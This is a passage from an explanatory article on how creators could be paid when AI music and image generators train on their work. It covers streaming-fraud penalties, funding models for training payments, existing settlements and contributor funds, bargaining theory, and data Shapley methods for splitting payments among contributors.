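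Penalties raise the expected cost of fake listening. The A.V. Club's *North Carolina man becomes first-ever guy to plead guilty* notes that services can charge fees for songs with abnormal listening. Suppose a bot account would earn $95 a month and costs $10. If the service only withholds royalties from the bots it catches, it has to catch almost 90% of them to make the business unprofitable. If it also charges $50 for each one it catches, about 59% is enough.

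The threat of prison deters fraud only if people think it's a real possibility. The Music Fights Fraud Alliance, an industry group, told the court in Smith's case that fraudsters saw little legal risk, according to Cooke. Smith's conviction was the first of its kind in the US, after an earlier case in Denmark. Prosecutors had wanted a sentence closer to four years.

A service that fined every artist with fake plays could punish artists who had nothing to do with them. If subscriber 4 is a bot, its 60 plays of Ben are camouflage, and Ben may know nothing about them. Anyone who wanted to hurt a rival could also send bots to play her songs. It is safer to cancel the fake plays for everyone and charge a penalty only where there is evidence that the artist or someone working for her arranged them.

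## Setting the size of the training payment and who pays it

Stopping bots does not help Cleo, who can earn money only from a training payment. Someone has to decide how large that payment should be and who owes it.

The choice of payer affects how much a training payment would raise, because AI music companies seem to earn far more from their users' subscriptions than AI songs earn from streaming. Suno's subscriptions bring in about $300 million a year. If AI tracks had the same share of paid plays on Spotify as the 0.16–0.49% estimated earlier for Deezer, they would have earned $18–54 million of the $11 billion that Spotify paid out in 2025. Their share on Spotify could be higher, but a percentage of Suno's revenue would probably still raise much more than the same percentage of what AI tracks earn there.

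### Ways to fund the payment

An AI company can pay a one-off sum for the right to train on each work. Contributors keep the money if the model fails but get nothing extra if it succeeds.

A recurring licence fee is a fixed amount for each month or year of use. At renewal, contributors can ask for more if the model is doing well, and the company can leave if the model is doing badly. But a trained model keeps what it learned after the licence ends, so contributors have little power at renewal unless the company must stop using the model when the licence ends. *Suno launches AI music models trained on licensed Warner and BMG catalogue* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Suno agreed to retire its earlier models as part of its settlement with Warner. *Does Music Need a New Royalty for the AI Era?* (Thurlow, 2026), a guest article in an investor's newsletter, proposes tying each licence to one model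 and one training run, ideally for a year at a time.

If contributors instead get a share of the AI service's revenue, they take on some of the company's risk and keep earning for as long as the model brings in money. They also need some way to check the company's accounts.

If the training payment is a share of what synthetic works earn from the pool, it usually comes out of the uploader's earnings, not the AI company's. A person who makes songs with Suno and uploads them to a streaming service collects the royalties, while Suno gets only his subscription fee. The streaming service would have to deduct the contributors' share before paying him, and it would need to know which generator he used, because different models have different contributors. Contributors would receive nothing for songs that people use only in videos or advertisements.

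A levy or a statutory remuneration right makes payment a legal duty. The risk depends on whether the law requires a fixed fee or a percentage. The main benefit is that contributors too small to negotiate a deal would still get something.

Suppose the owner of the synthetic catalogue also runs the model and expects to earn $11.20 a month for two years. He and the contributors agree on terms that would give the contributors half of the expected total, or $134.40. The table shows what they would receive if the forecast is right, too high or too low.

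| Terms | Catalogue earns $2.80 a month | $11.20 a month | $22.40 a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-off sum | $134.40 | $134.40 | $134.40 |
| $5.60 a month, which the owner can cancel after a year | $67.20 | $134.40 | $134.40 |
| Half of revenue | $33.60 | $134.40 | $268.80 |

A musician who needs to pay rent might reasonably prefer a one-off payment. A company with a million recordings can afford to wait for a share of revenue, especially if it has deals with several AI companies.

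None of these terms automatically rewards new work. A payment for recordings that already exist gives Ana no reason to make another. A revenue share gives her one only if new recordings can be added to the scheme and count towards later payments.

### What existing schemes pay

The largest one-off payment so far is compensation for piracy. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, agreed to pay $1.5 billion to authors and publishers whose books it had downloaded from pirate websites. AP (2026) reports that a judge approved the settlement in July 2026. An earlier judge, William Alsup, had ruled that training on lawfully acquired books was fair use but downloading pirated copies was not. Fair use is a US doctrine that allows some copying without permission. According to the Authors Guild's *Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement*, the class action covered only the piracy.

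Every claimed title gets the same amount, about $3,127 after costs, regardless of how well it sold or how much the model learned from it. To qualify, a book needed a standard identification number and timely registration with the US Copyright Office. Of the millions of titles that Anthropic downloaded, 482,460 met these conditions. Anthropic downloaded the books in 2021 and 2022, so books published since then earn nothing. The administrator scheduled a first instalment of $2,203.56 per title for late November 2026. The rest is due once Anthropic makes its final deposit, which it must do within 30 days of its stock-market listing that month.

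Shutterstock's Contributor Fund pays contributors an average of 20% of the revenue from datasets sold to AI developers, and divides the money according to how much of each person's content the datasets included. Shutterstock has let contributors opt out since January 2023, and since June 2023 it has also accepted some content solely for data licensing. New work can therefore earn money if a later dataset includes it, even if nobody would buy it as a stock picture.

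Payments per image were tiny in a 2023 survey of contributors by the stock photographer Robert Kneschke. PetaPixel's *Shutterstock May Have Paid Out Over $4 Million* (2023) reports an average of 0.78 cents and a median of 0.69 cents. At the median rate, the survey's median portfolio of 2,112 images would have earned about $15. The highest rate was 3.78 cents, which comes to about $56 for that contributor's 1,480 images.

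It's hard to tell how much the fund pays now. Shutterstock (2026) reported $56.1 million in second-quarter revenue from data, distribution and services, 16% less than a year earlier, but didn't say how much came from data licences. A 20% share of the full $56.1 million would be $11.2 million, so the fund's actual share for the quarter is lower.

Adobe pays a yearly bonus to contributors to its stock-image site whose work it considered for training Firefly, its family of AI generators. It paid the fourth bonus on 17 September 2026, based on how many of a contributor's works it considered for training in the year to 2 June and how many licences those works sold in that time. This seems to reward popular work more than Shutterstock's method does. But Adobe decides the amount, offers no opt-out and won't say whether there will be another bonus.

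An expert on Adobe's community forum wrote in *Adobe firefly bonus programme in 2025* (2025) that the company had never revealed the formula for its Firefly bonus. RedShark News found users reporting around $400 for 10,000 photos in 2025, or about 4 cents per photo. That is about five times Shutterstock's 2023 average, but a few forum posts aren't enough to establish what most contributors received.

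The record labels' deals with AI music companies are even less transparent. Universal settled with Udio, Suno's main rival, in October 2025, and Warner settled with Suno the next month. Thurlow says Warner's settlement was worth several million dollars and Universal's deal provides for a new service that uses only artists who opt in and doesn't allow downloads. In September 2026, Suno launched v6, a set of models trained partly on music licensed from Warner, BMG and Believe (Music Business Worldwide, *Suno v6 AI music models launch in partnership with Warner Music, BMG*, 2026). The next day, ElevenLabs (2026) announced a multi-year licence with Universal. Public accounts of these deals don't give a price per recording or a percentage of revenue.

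Some of the label deals combine a training fee with an output fee, according to Wolters Kluwer. Thurlow adds that some early deals divide the money by streaming plays. Under those deals, Cleo would get nothing even from a payment meant for training, because she has no plays.

Collecting societies are more open about their rates. GEMA's is 30% of an AI provider's net income. STIM, GEMA's Swedish counterpart, introduced a licence in 2025 that combines an upfront payment with a share of revenue. But companies pay a published rate only if they accept it. GEMA had to take Suno to court, and won its copyright case in Munich on 31 July 2026.

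### What sets the amount

A deal has to leave both sides at least as well off as they would be without one. In John Nash's bargaining model, a standard tool in economics, two equally strong sides split the gain from the deal equally. If V is what the synthetic catalogue earns, c is the cost of running the model, a is what the contributors would gain if there were no deal, and b is what the owner would then earn, the contributors receive

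a + ½ × (V − c − a − b)

The table applies this formula to the catalogue's monthly $11.20. Each row changes one assumption and sets the other terms to zero.

| Situation | Training payment |
|---|---|
| Without a deal, neither side gets anything | $5.60 |
| Running the model costs $2 | $4.60 |
| The owner could earn $8 using other recordings | $1.60 |
| The owner can legally use these recordings without a deal | $0 |
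| Without the catalogue, subscriber 4 would cancel | $7.70 |
| Without the catalogue, subscriber 4 would stay and play only Ben | $11.20 |

The last two rows account for dilution. If subscriber 4 would cancel without the catalogue, Ana and Ben would gain $4.20 from keeping it off the platform, so they would want at least that much to agree to a deal. If subscriber 4 would stay, Ana and Ben would gain the full $11.20, and paying them that much would leave nothing for the catalogue's owner. A catalogue that brings no new money into a fixed pool can't make both sides better off. Real contributors can rarely block a catalogue, which is probably why they might accept less.

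The law on training affects the size of the training payment most, because it determines what an AI company can do without a deal. Thurlow describes three possibilities in the US. If rightsholders have enough legal leverage, AI companies will negotiate. If courts find that training infringes copyright, Congress might create a compulsory licence. If courts find that training is fair use, companies will pay only when they want to, for instance to get clean, well-labelled files.

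US courts hadn't settled whether AI companies need a licence to train on music when NPR covered the dispute in August 2026. Alsup's ruling on books suggests that how a company got its data may matter as much as how it used the data. Under that ruling, a company could buy one copy of a book and train on it without a licence, so an author's consent might be worth little more than the cover price. Piracy raised the payment to $3,127, which is still much closer to $750 than to $150,000. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) gives the first of those figures as common in copyright cases and the second as the maximum for wilful infringement.

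Universal and Sony are now making a similar argument against Suno. In August 2026 they added a claim that the company had bypassed YouTube's protection against downloading. Suno admitted using a downloading tool to get training audio from YouTube, but disputed the labels' right to bring the claim. Music Business Worldwide reports that another rightsholder, Round Hill Music, is seeking damages that it says could reach $1 billion. Claims of this size give Suno a strong reason to settle even if it expects to win on training itself.

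Legal pressure probably also explains much of the gap between $3,127 for a book and less than a cent for a stock photo. The extra work that goes into a book hardly accounts for a ratio of about 400,000 to one. Shutterstock and Adobe both say their existing terms allowed them to train on contributors' work, so photographers had no comparable lawsuit to threaten.

**Substitutes for any one contributor's work.** Suno trained v6 from scratch without recordings from Universal or Sony, and says the new models are more capable than the old ones. A company that can do without two of the three largest labels can do without any one musician. But Suno might have had much more trouble if Warner, BMG and Believe had refused too.

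Contributors can get far more by bargaining together than by bargaining separately. Suppose a model trained on 1,000 musicians earns $10,000 a month. Losing any one musician would reduce that by $1, and losing all of them would reduce it to zero. A musician who bargains alone therefore has only $1 to split with the company, and an equal split gives her 50 cents. If all 1,000 musicians made separate deals on these terms, they would get $500 in total, compared with $5,000 if they bargained as a group and split the full $10,000 equally with the company.

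Luo and colleagues find that creators' threat to leave can force a platform to protect their sales even when it pays nothing for training data. Their model has only two creators, though, and each one's work substantially improves the AI. It also assumes the platform's AI couldn't make money without their work, because customers could use general-purpose AI instead. The threat would be much weaker on a platform with millions of photographers.

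A union, label or collecting society can bargain for a group, but each has problems. AI companies may challenge powerful rightsholders under competition law, and Suno has already accused Universal and Sony of anticompetitive behaviour. Thurlow worries more about small labels and publishers, which have to accept whatever terms are left after AI companies make deals with the largest ones.

Paying contributors a share of revenue can make a model unprofitable, because the company owes that share regardless of its computing costs. If the synthetic catalogue's model cost $7 a month to run and contributors received half of its $11.20 in revenue, the owner would lose $1.40 a month. He would shut it down, and the contributors would get nothing. A share of profit avoids this, but a company can then reduce what it owes by reporting higher costs. GEMA's minimum royalty deals with part of this problem.

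### Payment required by law

Contributors who can't bargain effectively might do better if the law set the payment. Luo and colleagues note that the European Parliament is among those calling for compensation and a right to opt out of training. Several legal scholars have proposed an EU-wide remuneration right that authors and performers would hold in addition to their existing copyright and couldn't sign away to a label or publisher. According to Wolters Kluwer, the idea began with complaints about low pay from streaming, and scholars later extended it to generative AI.

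It isn't clear what the right would apply to. Streaming royalties are based on plays, but nobody plays Cleo's archive when a model generates a song. The law could base the payment on the training fee, the output fee or both. A payment for output would need a way to trace each song to the works that influenced it, unless the law divided the money by a fixed rule.

Thurlow proposes that AI companies pay a fee for each training run and then a percentage of their revenue from the output, including subscriptions and sales to other businesses. A collective body would receive the money and pay recording and song owners separately. AI companies would have to disclose their training data confidentially to that body or an auditor. Thurlow accepts that tracing each output to particular training works isn't practical yet, and would rely for now on artists' names in prompts and a general pool.

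The main objection to a remuneration right is that it only redistributes a sum that stays small. Wolters Kluwer calls this a "distribution of scarcity". Listeners don't seem willing to pay more for music, and large companies would still keep much of the money. If an AI track's royalties come from a fixed pool, as in the worked example, requiring the track's owner to pay contributors doesn't increase the $28.

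The objection is weaker when AI companies pay out of their own revenue, because some of that money is new to music. A hobbyist who subscribes to Suno might otherwise have spent the money on something else. But the total is modest. Thurlow cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that AI music earns about $400 million a year now and could earn $2.1 billion by 2030. If GEMA's 30% rate applied to all of it, contributors would get about $120 million now and $630 million in 2030. The 2030 figure is less than 6% of what Spotify alone paid out in 2025. GEMA's rate covers only songs, so payments for recordings would add to these amounts.

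Redistribution can also be worthwhile in itself. SoundExchange, which collects US digital radio royalties for recordings, is meant to pay 45% directly to the featured artist. Under that rule, an artist whose contract gives her 20% of what her label receives would more than double her income from the same royalty. The total would stay the same, so the label would get less. Labels would therefore have a reason to resist such a rule, as Thurlow expects them to.

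A legal right to payment could also have a downside for contributors. If it came with a compulsory licence, Ana could no longer refuse to let a company train on her voice, and a court or regulator would set the price. A small payment may not make up for losing the right to refuse, especially for a musician who would never agree to training. NPR reports that musicians' groups are asking for consent and transparency as well as payment.

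### What reaches the individual

The Anthropic settlement has unusually clear accounts. Claimants came forward for 440,490 titles, 91.3% of those eligible. Using the final approval figures in Writer Beware, the money for each claimed title divides like this:

| | Per title |
|---|---|
| Settlement fund | $3,405 |
| Lawyers' fees | −$231 |
| Expenses, administration reserve and awards to the named plaintiffs | −$47 |
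| Left for rightsholders | $3,127 |
| Author's half, if a publisher still holds rights | $1,564 |

The lawyers asked for $187.5 million, and the judge awarded them $101.6 million. Three outside law firms and a class member later filed appeals, mostly about fees. Even the original request would have cost authors much less than the publishers' half does. Bloomsbury has 14,087 eligible titles and could receive about $21 million.

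The equal split is only a default for trade and university press books, so authors and publishers can claim different shares if their contract sets them. Authors whose rights have reverted get the whole amount. According to the Anthropic Copyright Settlement website, disputed titles miss the first round of payments, and a court-appointed official decides any dispute the parties can't resolve. An author whose publisher failed to register the copyright gets nothing from the fund, although the Authors Guild says Macmillan has offered to compensate its authors for that mistake.

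In music, a training payment may pass through a label, a publisher and a collecting society before it reaches a musician. The American Federation of Musicians, a union, sued Universal and Warner in June 2026, alleging that they had licensed recordings to two AI companies without paying the session musicians who played on them, according to Law360's *Musicians Say UMG, Warner Stiffed Them On AI Licensing*. Session musicians play on other artists' recordings, and their union agreement requires labels to negotiate payment for any "new use" of a recording. The union argues that AI training is a new use.

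The labels reply that the agreement sets no rate for AI, so the union should raise the matter in contract talks rather than in court. Houghton (2026) writes in *AFM Union Battles UMG and Warner Over AI Licensing Payouts* that Universal and Warner may have to disclose their AI licences to the union if the judge lets the case continue. The case might therefore reveal which recordings the labels licensed, even if the musicians lose.

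Featured artists have their own contracts, which can be just as unfavourable. Three musicians sued Universal in the Netherlands for at least half of its income from their streams and downloads, instead of 20%. In 2025 the court upheld their contracts. It found that the musicians hadn't shown that an equal split was standard, and that the Dutch fair-pay rule they relied on was newer than the contracts. A similar contract might give an artist 20% of a training payment, or no cash until she has repaid her advance.

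Recordings get about 80% of the money from streaming, but a deal between the AI audio company ElevenLabs and two rights groups, Merlin and Kobalt, splits the money equally between recordings and songs. Thurlow argues that an equal split makes sense for training because a model learns from both at the same time.

Suppose a training payment of $5.60 goes to a singer who writes her own songs and has no publisher, but whose label pays her 20% of the recording's share. If 80% of the payment goes to the recording and 20% to the song, she gets 90 cents for the recording and $1.12 for the song, or $2.02 in total. With an equal split, she gets 56 cents for the recording and $2.80 for the song, or $3.36 in total. Ana owns all her rights, so she would keep the full $5.60 under either split, minus anything a collecting society deducted for its costs.

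Stock photographers have fewer intermediaries, but the platform keeps a large share. For every $100 that an AI company pays Shutterstock for data, contributors get $20 on average. Shutterstock also waits for the fund to build up enough money before distributing it, so payment dates are hard to predict.

Minimum payouts can further delay small payments. Adobe normally requires a balance of $25, including earnings from ordinary sales, before a contributor can withdraw money. At 4 cents per photo, someone with no sales would need a bonus on 625 photos to reach that minimum. Adobe lowered it to $1 for three months after the 2026 bonus, so 25 photos would be enough. The lower minimum applies to only one withdrawal, and Adobe also deducts US tax where it applies.

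### The $5.60 in the worked example

In the worked example, the platform keeps the pro-rata rule but deducts half of the synthetic catalogue's $11.20 for contributors. The catalogue's owner keeps $5.60, and Ana, Ben and Cleo divide the other $5.60. Ana and Ben also receive their usage payments of $7.00 and $9.80 as before. Half is a simple fraction, but it is higher than the published rates. Contributors would get $3.36 at GEMA's 30% and $2.24 at Shutterstock's 20%.

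Even at a 50% rate, if Ana and Ben got the entire $5.60 training payment, they would have $22.40 between them, compared with $28 if the catalogue didn't exist and subscriber 4 stayed. The payment would make up only half of what they lost to dilution, and Cleo's share has to come out of it too.

The training payment also depends on how the platform divides the pool. A payment of half the catalogue's income would be $3.50 if AI plays counted at half weight, $2.80 under the user-centric rule and nothing if the platform stopped paying for AI tracks.

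## Splitting the training payment by data Shapley

Ana, Ben and Cleo have $5.60 to divide for the use of their recordings in training. Data Shapley uses a method that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953, the same one that gives the equal split among streaming artists. It averages how much a contributor's recordings improve the model when added to each possible group of the other contributors.

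### Working out the three shares

Someone first has to score the model that each group of contributors could have produced. Suppose a model trained on Ana's recordings alone scores 6, on Ben's alone 6, on Cleo's alone 2, on any two contributors' recordings 8, and on all three 10. Ana and Ben make similar music, so once the model has learned from one of them, the other adds only 2. Cleo's recordings are unlike theirs and add 2 to any group.

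As with the streaming artists, the contributors join one at a time, and each gets credit for what they add on arrival. The table lists all six joining orders.

| Order of joining | Ana adds | Ben adds | Cleo adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, Ben, Cleo | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| Ana, Cleo, Ben | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| Ben, Ana, Cleo | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| Ben, Cleo, Ana | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| Cleo, Ana, Ben | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| Cleo, Ben, Ana | 2 | 6 | 2 |
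| Average | 4 | 4 | 2 |

The averages are the Shapley values. They add up to 10, so Ana and Ben each get 40% of the $5.60, or $2.24, and Cleo gets 20%, or $1.12.

The general formula does the same thing without listing the orders. For n contributors, the Shapley value of contributor i is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

The sum runs over every group S that doesn't include i, |S| is the number of people in the group, and v(S) is the worth of a model trained on their work. The first bracket is the fraction of joining orders in which the people who join before i are exactly those in S, and the second is what i adds to the group. For Ana, the terms are ⅓ × 6 for joining first, ⅙ × 2 for joining after Ben, ⅙ × 6 for joining after Cleo and ⅓ × 2 for joining last, and they again add up to 4.

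### The four properties

Shapley's rule is the only one with all four of the properties called efficiency, symmetry, dummy and linearity. In *An Economic Solution to Copyright Challenges of Generative AI*, Wang, Deng and colleagues (2024) propose using it for royalties and argue that these properties make it fair.

Efficiency means that the values add up to the worth of the full model, so the contributors receive the whole $5.60. *Is Data Shapley Not Better than Random in Data Selection?* (2026) notes that this property comes from cases where people share something transferable, such as money. It matters less to an engineer who only wants to find bad training data, but a royalty scheme needs it.

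Symmetry means that two contributors who add the same amount to every group get the same payment. Ana and Ben get equal payments even if Ben is famous, has a better lawyer or spent years longer on his recordings.

Under the dummy property, someone who adds the same amount to every group gets that amount. Cleo always adds 2, so her value is 2. A musician whose recordings never improve the model gets nothing, however many of them the company used, whereas Shutterstock's fund pays by volume.

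Linearity means that if two measures of worth are added together, a contributor's value under the combined measure is the sum of their values under each. A collecting society could therefore calculate Ana's value for each generated song and add up the results, or calculate it once for all the songs together, and get the same total.

### Comparison with leave-one-out

Leave-one-out is a simpler method that compares the full model with one trained without a given contributor's data. In the example, removing any one person's data reduces the model's worth from 10 to 8, so Ana, Ben and Cleo each score 2. Those scores add up to only 6. If the platform paid 56 cents per point, as under the Shapley split, each contributor would get $1.12 and $2.24 would be left over. If it raised the payments to use all the money, each would get $1.87.

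Cleo would then earn as much as Ana, although a model trained on Ana's data alone is worth three times as much as one trained on Cleo's alone. Ana and Ben each seem dispensable only because the other's data is in the training set. Data Shapley splits their 4 points of overlap evenly, deducting 2 from each one's 6. Wang and colleagues give the extreme case of two owners with nearly identical data, who would both score about zero under leave-one-out even if removing both datasets would make the model much worse.

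The gap grows with the number of contributors. In the earlier example of 1,000 musicians whose work earns $10,000 a month, removing any one of them lowers revenue by $1, so leave-one-out credits them with $1,000 in total. If they are interchangeable, data Shapley credits each with $10, which adds up to the full $10,000.

Leave-one-out measures what the AI company would lose if one person withdrew, so it's a better guide than data Shapley to what a musician could demand on her own.

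*An Efficient Framework for Crediting Data Contributors of Diffusion Models* (2024) suggests that data Shapley is much better than leave-one-out at predicting how well an image generator performs when trained on only some of the contributors. Lin, Lu and colleagues scored each contributor with both methods, then added up the scores in each of 100 random groups containing half of the contributors. They retrained a model on each group's data and checked whether groups with higher totals produced better models. With 258 Post-Impressionist artists, the rank correlation between total score and model performance was 61% for data Shapley and 4% for leave-one-out. With 20 categories of photographs, it was 61% and 31%.

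The test somewhat favours data Shapley, which averages over groups of different sizes, while leave-one-out removes only one person from the full set. Data Shapley also scored only 26% with photographs of 50 celebrities, which would be a poor basis for exact payments. Even an accurate ranking can reflect small differences between contributors. When Lin and colleagues removed the 40% of artists with the highest Shapley values, the model's aesthetic score fell by less than 2%.

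### The Shapley Royalty Share

So far the worth of each group has been an invented number. Wang and colleagues propose calculating it from the probability that a model would generate a particular output. Take a song from the synthetic catalogue and a model trained on Ana's recordings plus material in the public domain. Any exact song is extremely unlikely, so the useful figure is how much likelier it is under this model than under one trained on public-domain material alone:

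v(S) = log₂ [p_S(song | prompt) ÷ p_∅(song | prompt)]

Here p_S is the probability under the model trained on group S, and p_∅ is the probability under the public-domain model. With base-2 logarithms, worth is measured in bits, and each extra bit doubles the likelihood. Ana's 6 would then mean that her recordings make the song 64 times as likely, and the full model's 10 would mean 1,024 times as likely.

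A contributor's Shapley Royalty Share is her Shapley value divided by the sum of everyone's, with negative values counted as zero. Values can be negative because some recordings make a given song less likely, as a folk archive might do for a techno track. Without the zero rule, contributors could owe money, and few musicians would join a scheme on those terms. If the values were 6, 5 and −1, a strict split would charge the third contributor 56 cents. With the zero rule, she pays nothing and the others get $3.05 and $2.55.

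Converting the values into shares weakens two of the four properties. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that efficiency loses its meaning, because any set of shares adds up to 100%. Linearity also fails. Suppose three contributors, the last of them Cleo, have values of 4, 4 and 2 for one song and 0, 0 and 2 for another, and they are owed a total of $5.60 per song. Cleo gets $6.72 if the platform calculates each song's shares separately. If it adds up the values first, each contributor has 4, so Cleo gets $3.73.

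Wang and colleagues tested the method on paintings by Van Gogh, Monet, Picasso and Rembrandt. They further trained Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator, on the WikiArt collection without those four painters, then fine-tuned this base model on different combinations of the four. They calculated shares for both original and generated pictures, and the largest share went to the painter whose style the picture followed. When a prompt asked for a blend of Van Gogh, Monet and Picasso, the method credited those three painters. A similar test with the logos of Sprite, Starbucks, Vodafone and Google also gave the most credit to the matching brand.

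For text, the researchers used a language model with 410 million parameters and the Pile, a public collection of text. They trained the model on general web pages and then treated five parts of the Pile as if each had a separate owner: medical abstracts, full medical papers, Wikipedia, computer code and proceedings of the European Parliament. For a medical abstract, the collection of abstracts had the highest value, and the full papers also scored well. Wikipedia's value was small, and the value of the parliamentary proceedings, many of which aren't in English, was negative. For text from a programming forum, computer code had the highest value.

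Most of the tests have an obvious answer, so they show that the method can usually rank contributors sensibly, but not whether a 60–40 split is more accurate than an 80–20 split. The painting test also measured only what further training on the four painters' work added, because Stable Diffusion had already learned from billions of web images, which very probably included works by all four.

Wang and colleagues also suggest setting the AI developer's share by treating the developer as another contributor, without whom every group is worth nothing. In the worked example, this gives the developer 57% of the catalogue's $11.20, or $6.35. Ana and Ben get $1.87 each and Cleo gets $1.12. If the three musicians' work didn't overlap, the developer would get half, so replaceable contributors lose money to the developer under this method too. The method probably overstates the developer's share because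 it assumes that no other company could train a model on the same recordings.

### Output that owes nothing to the contributors

In another test, Wang and colleagues asked for Coca-Cola and DHL logos, which were not in any of the four owners' data. The royalty shares came out nearly equal, which the researchers consider a good result because no owner gets a disproportionate share.

It is hard to reconcile with the dummy property, though, which would give each of the four zero rather than a quarter if none of them contributed anything. The shares add up to 100% however small the values are. If Ana, Ben and Cleo each made a song likelier by 0.1 bits, or about 7%, they would get $1.87 each, the same $5.60 in total as for a song that they made 1,024 times as likely. With values that small, random variation in training could easily decide the split.

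The split can also be uneven. When Wang and colleagues used a set of maths problems, every owner except Wikipedia had a very low or negative value. If negative values were set to zero, Wikipedia would have received nearly all of the royalty, however little it had helped.

An equal split could be acceptable if the $5.60 is a general fee for permission to train, because the contributors would then have earned it whatever the model produced. Equal shares are a tolerable default among a few owners of similar size, but paying a label with a million recordings the same as Cleo makes little sense. In that case, it would be more reasonable to divide the money in proportion to how much music each owner licensed.

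If the payment is meant to reflect what contributors added to a particular song, it should shrink when they added little. A platform could multiply it by 1 − 2⁻ᵛ, where v is the contributors' combined worth in bits. This is the fraction of the song's likelihood that the public-domain model wouldn't have supplied. The payment would barely change for the song with 10 bits, at $5.59, but would fall to $1.05 for the song with 0.3 bits. The rest could stay with the AI company or go into a general fund.

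This choice could affect a lot of money, because someone who asks for calm piano music for studying may well get a song with no strong link to any contributor.

### The cost of training on every group

The worked example requires training seven models, one for each group with at least one person in it. With n contributors, there are 2ⁿ groups, including the empty one. Twenty contributors form about a million groups, and the 258 artists in Lin and colleagues' test form more than 10⁷⁷.

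A platform can reduce the work by using a random sample of joining orders instead of all of them. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) does this with 64 orders. It also trains smaller stand-in models and stores the results to avoid training on the same group twice.

The estimates are still rough. Ana adds 6 in half of the orders and 2 in the other half, so an estimate of her value of 4 from 64 random orders would typically be off by about 0.25, or 14 cents of her $2.24. The error falls only with the square root of the number of orders, so reducing it to one cent would take about 12,500 orders.

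Lin and colleagues instead shortened each training run by removing the less important parameters from a finished model and briefly fine-tuning the rest on each group's images. This took 10 to 23 minutes per group and was 5 to 19 times faster than full retraining, but the models were much smaller than commercial ones.

In-Run Data Shapley avoids retraining altogether. Wang, Mittal and colleagues (2024), in *Data Shapley in One Training Run*, use the fact that a model learns in many small steps, each based on a batch of training items. Every item in the batch pushes the model's parameters in some direction. If that push also reduces the model's error on a chosen test item, such as a generated text, the training item gets credit. To a first approximation, its credit at step t is

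ηₜ × ∇ℓ(test item) · ∇ℓ(training item)

where ηₜ is the size of the step and ∇ℓ is the gradient, the direction in which the error on an item rises fastest. The product is positive when the two gradients point in similar directions, and negative when they conflict. By linearity, the credits from all steps add up to the item's total value.

This version ignores overlap between items in the same batch. A more precise version adds a term for how the items interact, so that similar ones share credit. In tests on GPT-2, an early language model, the simple version took only slightly longer than ordinary training, and the more precise one took about twice as long.

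In-Run Data Shapley is fast because it tracks a single model trained on everyone's work, without estimating how good a model trained on Cleo's work alone would be. A contributor's credit can also depend on when her work comes up in training. Wang, Mittal and colleagues found that general web pages helped with a maths text during the first few steps, but their value soon turned negative and then settled near zero.

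The Shapley values seem to contain useful information. About 16% of the training texts had negative values, and a new model trained without them reached the same error in about 25% fewer training steps.

In another test, Wang, Mittal and colleagues used stories that shared a training text's topic but not its wording. Data Shapley ranked the original text about 142nd out of 320,000 on average, while a method based on matching words ranked it around 21,000th. The researchers argue that some owners should be paid even when the output doesn't resemble their work. That seems right in principle, but a high rank doesn't show how much to pay, because the 142nd most useful text could still account for a tiny part of the total.

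The method is hard to use for royalties because it needs the test items before training begins, and the songs in the synthetic catalogue don't exist until the model has finished training. The company could save copies of the model during training and use them to estimate the values later, though less accurately.

The original method also assumes that models are trained with a simple procedure called stochastic gradient descent (SGD), but most large models use Adam, which adjusts each step according to earlier ones. Wang, Mittal and colleagues considered SGD a workable substitute. *In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that values calculated for SGD had a correlation of only about 0.11 with true contributions under Adam. The SGD version did better, at 0.74, on a test of predicted changes in performance. The paper's corrected version scored above 0.99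 and kept about 95% of normal training speed.

Ding and colleagues retrained models to compare values under the two procedures and found a correlation of just 0.06. Some of that disagreement may be noise, because values for single training items can vary a lot between retrainings. But *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (2026) identifies this kind of mismatch as the largest source of error in methods that follow a training run. Once it is corrected, step size and training length matter most. Its tests covered classification and language models, so they don't show how accurate such methods would be for the diffusion models behind many image generators.

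### A few large owners or millions of individuals

Data Shapley is much easier to use with a handful of large owners, which is the case Wang, Deng and colleagues have in mind. If the three major labels were separate contributors and all independent musicians formed a fourth, a company would need to train only 15 models in addition to the public-domain model. Each owner's data would also make a clear difference to the model.

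In *ShapleyLaw*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) suggest that small models might be enough to calculate such shares. They treated languages as contributors and used In-Run Data Shapley to estimate how much training on each language helped with the others. The results from a 50-million-parameter model had a correlation of 0.999 with those from a model about five times larger, or 0.989 when each language's effect on itself was left out. Values from the small model also helped predict the performance of models with up to 1.46 billion parameters.

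This would save a lot of money if it also worked for record labels. But languages differ in obvious ways that even a small model can learn, while the major labels all sell pop, rock and hip-hop. A small model might miss the differences between their catalogs that matter in a large one.

With millions of contributors, random variation between training runs can be far larger than individual Shapley values. Suppose a million musicians each account for a millionth of a model's performance, and retraining the same model randomly changes its performance by 0.1%. That variation is 1,000 times larger than one musician's contribution, so a company would have to compare models trained with and without that musician's work about a million times, and average the results, just to make the noise as small as the contribution. Wang, Deng and colleagues accept that payments for very small sources would be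 tiny and could be noisy.

Setting negative values to zero makes this worse. If a musician's true value is zero, her estimated value will be above zero about half the time and below zero the other half. The scheme pays her when the estimate is above zero but doesn't charge her when it is below, so on average she gets money for noise. With enough such musicians, these payments could take a significant part of the pool from people who contributed.

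Working out a separate split for every generated song would also be expensive. *Shapley Values-Powered Framework for Fair Reward Split in Content Produced by GenAI* (Glinsky and Sokolsky, 2024) proposes paying each time an AI picture sells, because nobody knows at the time of training which data customers will want. It suggests that 1% of the data might account for all the generated content. The method works from the prompt and the picture, without access to the training data. It divides credit between the artist's style and the model's ability to apply that style to new subjects, so it suits a prompt for a space shuttle by Van Gogh better than one that names no artist.

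Wang, Deng and colleagues would instead calculate shares for a random sample of sales and apply the average to all revenue. This works if the price of an output doesn't depend on who contributed to it, which is a reasonable assumption when every generation costs the same. It could fail in a streaming pool, where some songs earn far more than others. If Ana's influence makes songs popular, a random sample of songs would underpay her. A random sample of plays would avoid this, because popular songs would appear more often.

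Grouping musicians by label makes the calculation manageable but doesn't determine how to split each group's payment among its members. Ana and Cleo would each still need a rule for dividing the independents' share among perhaps a million people.

### Choosing what counts as worth

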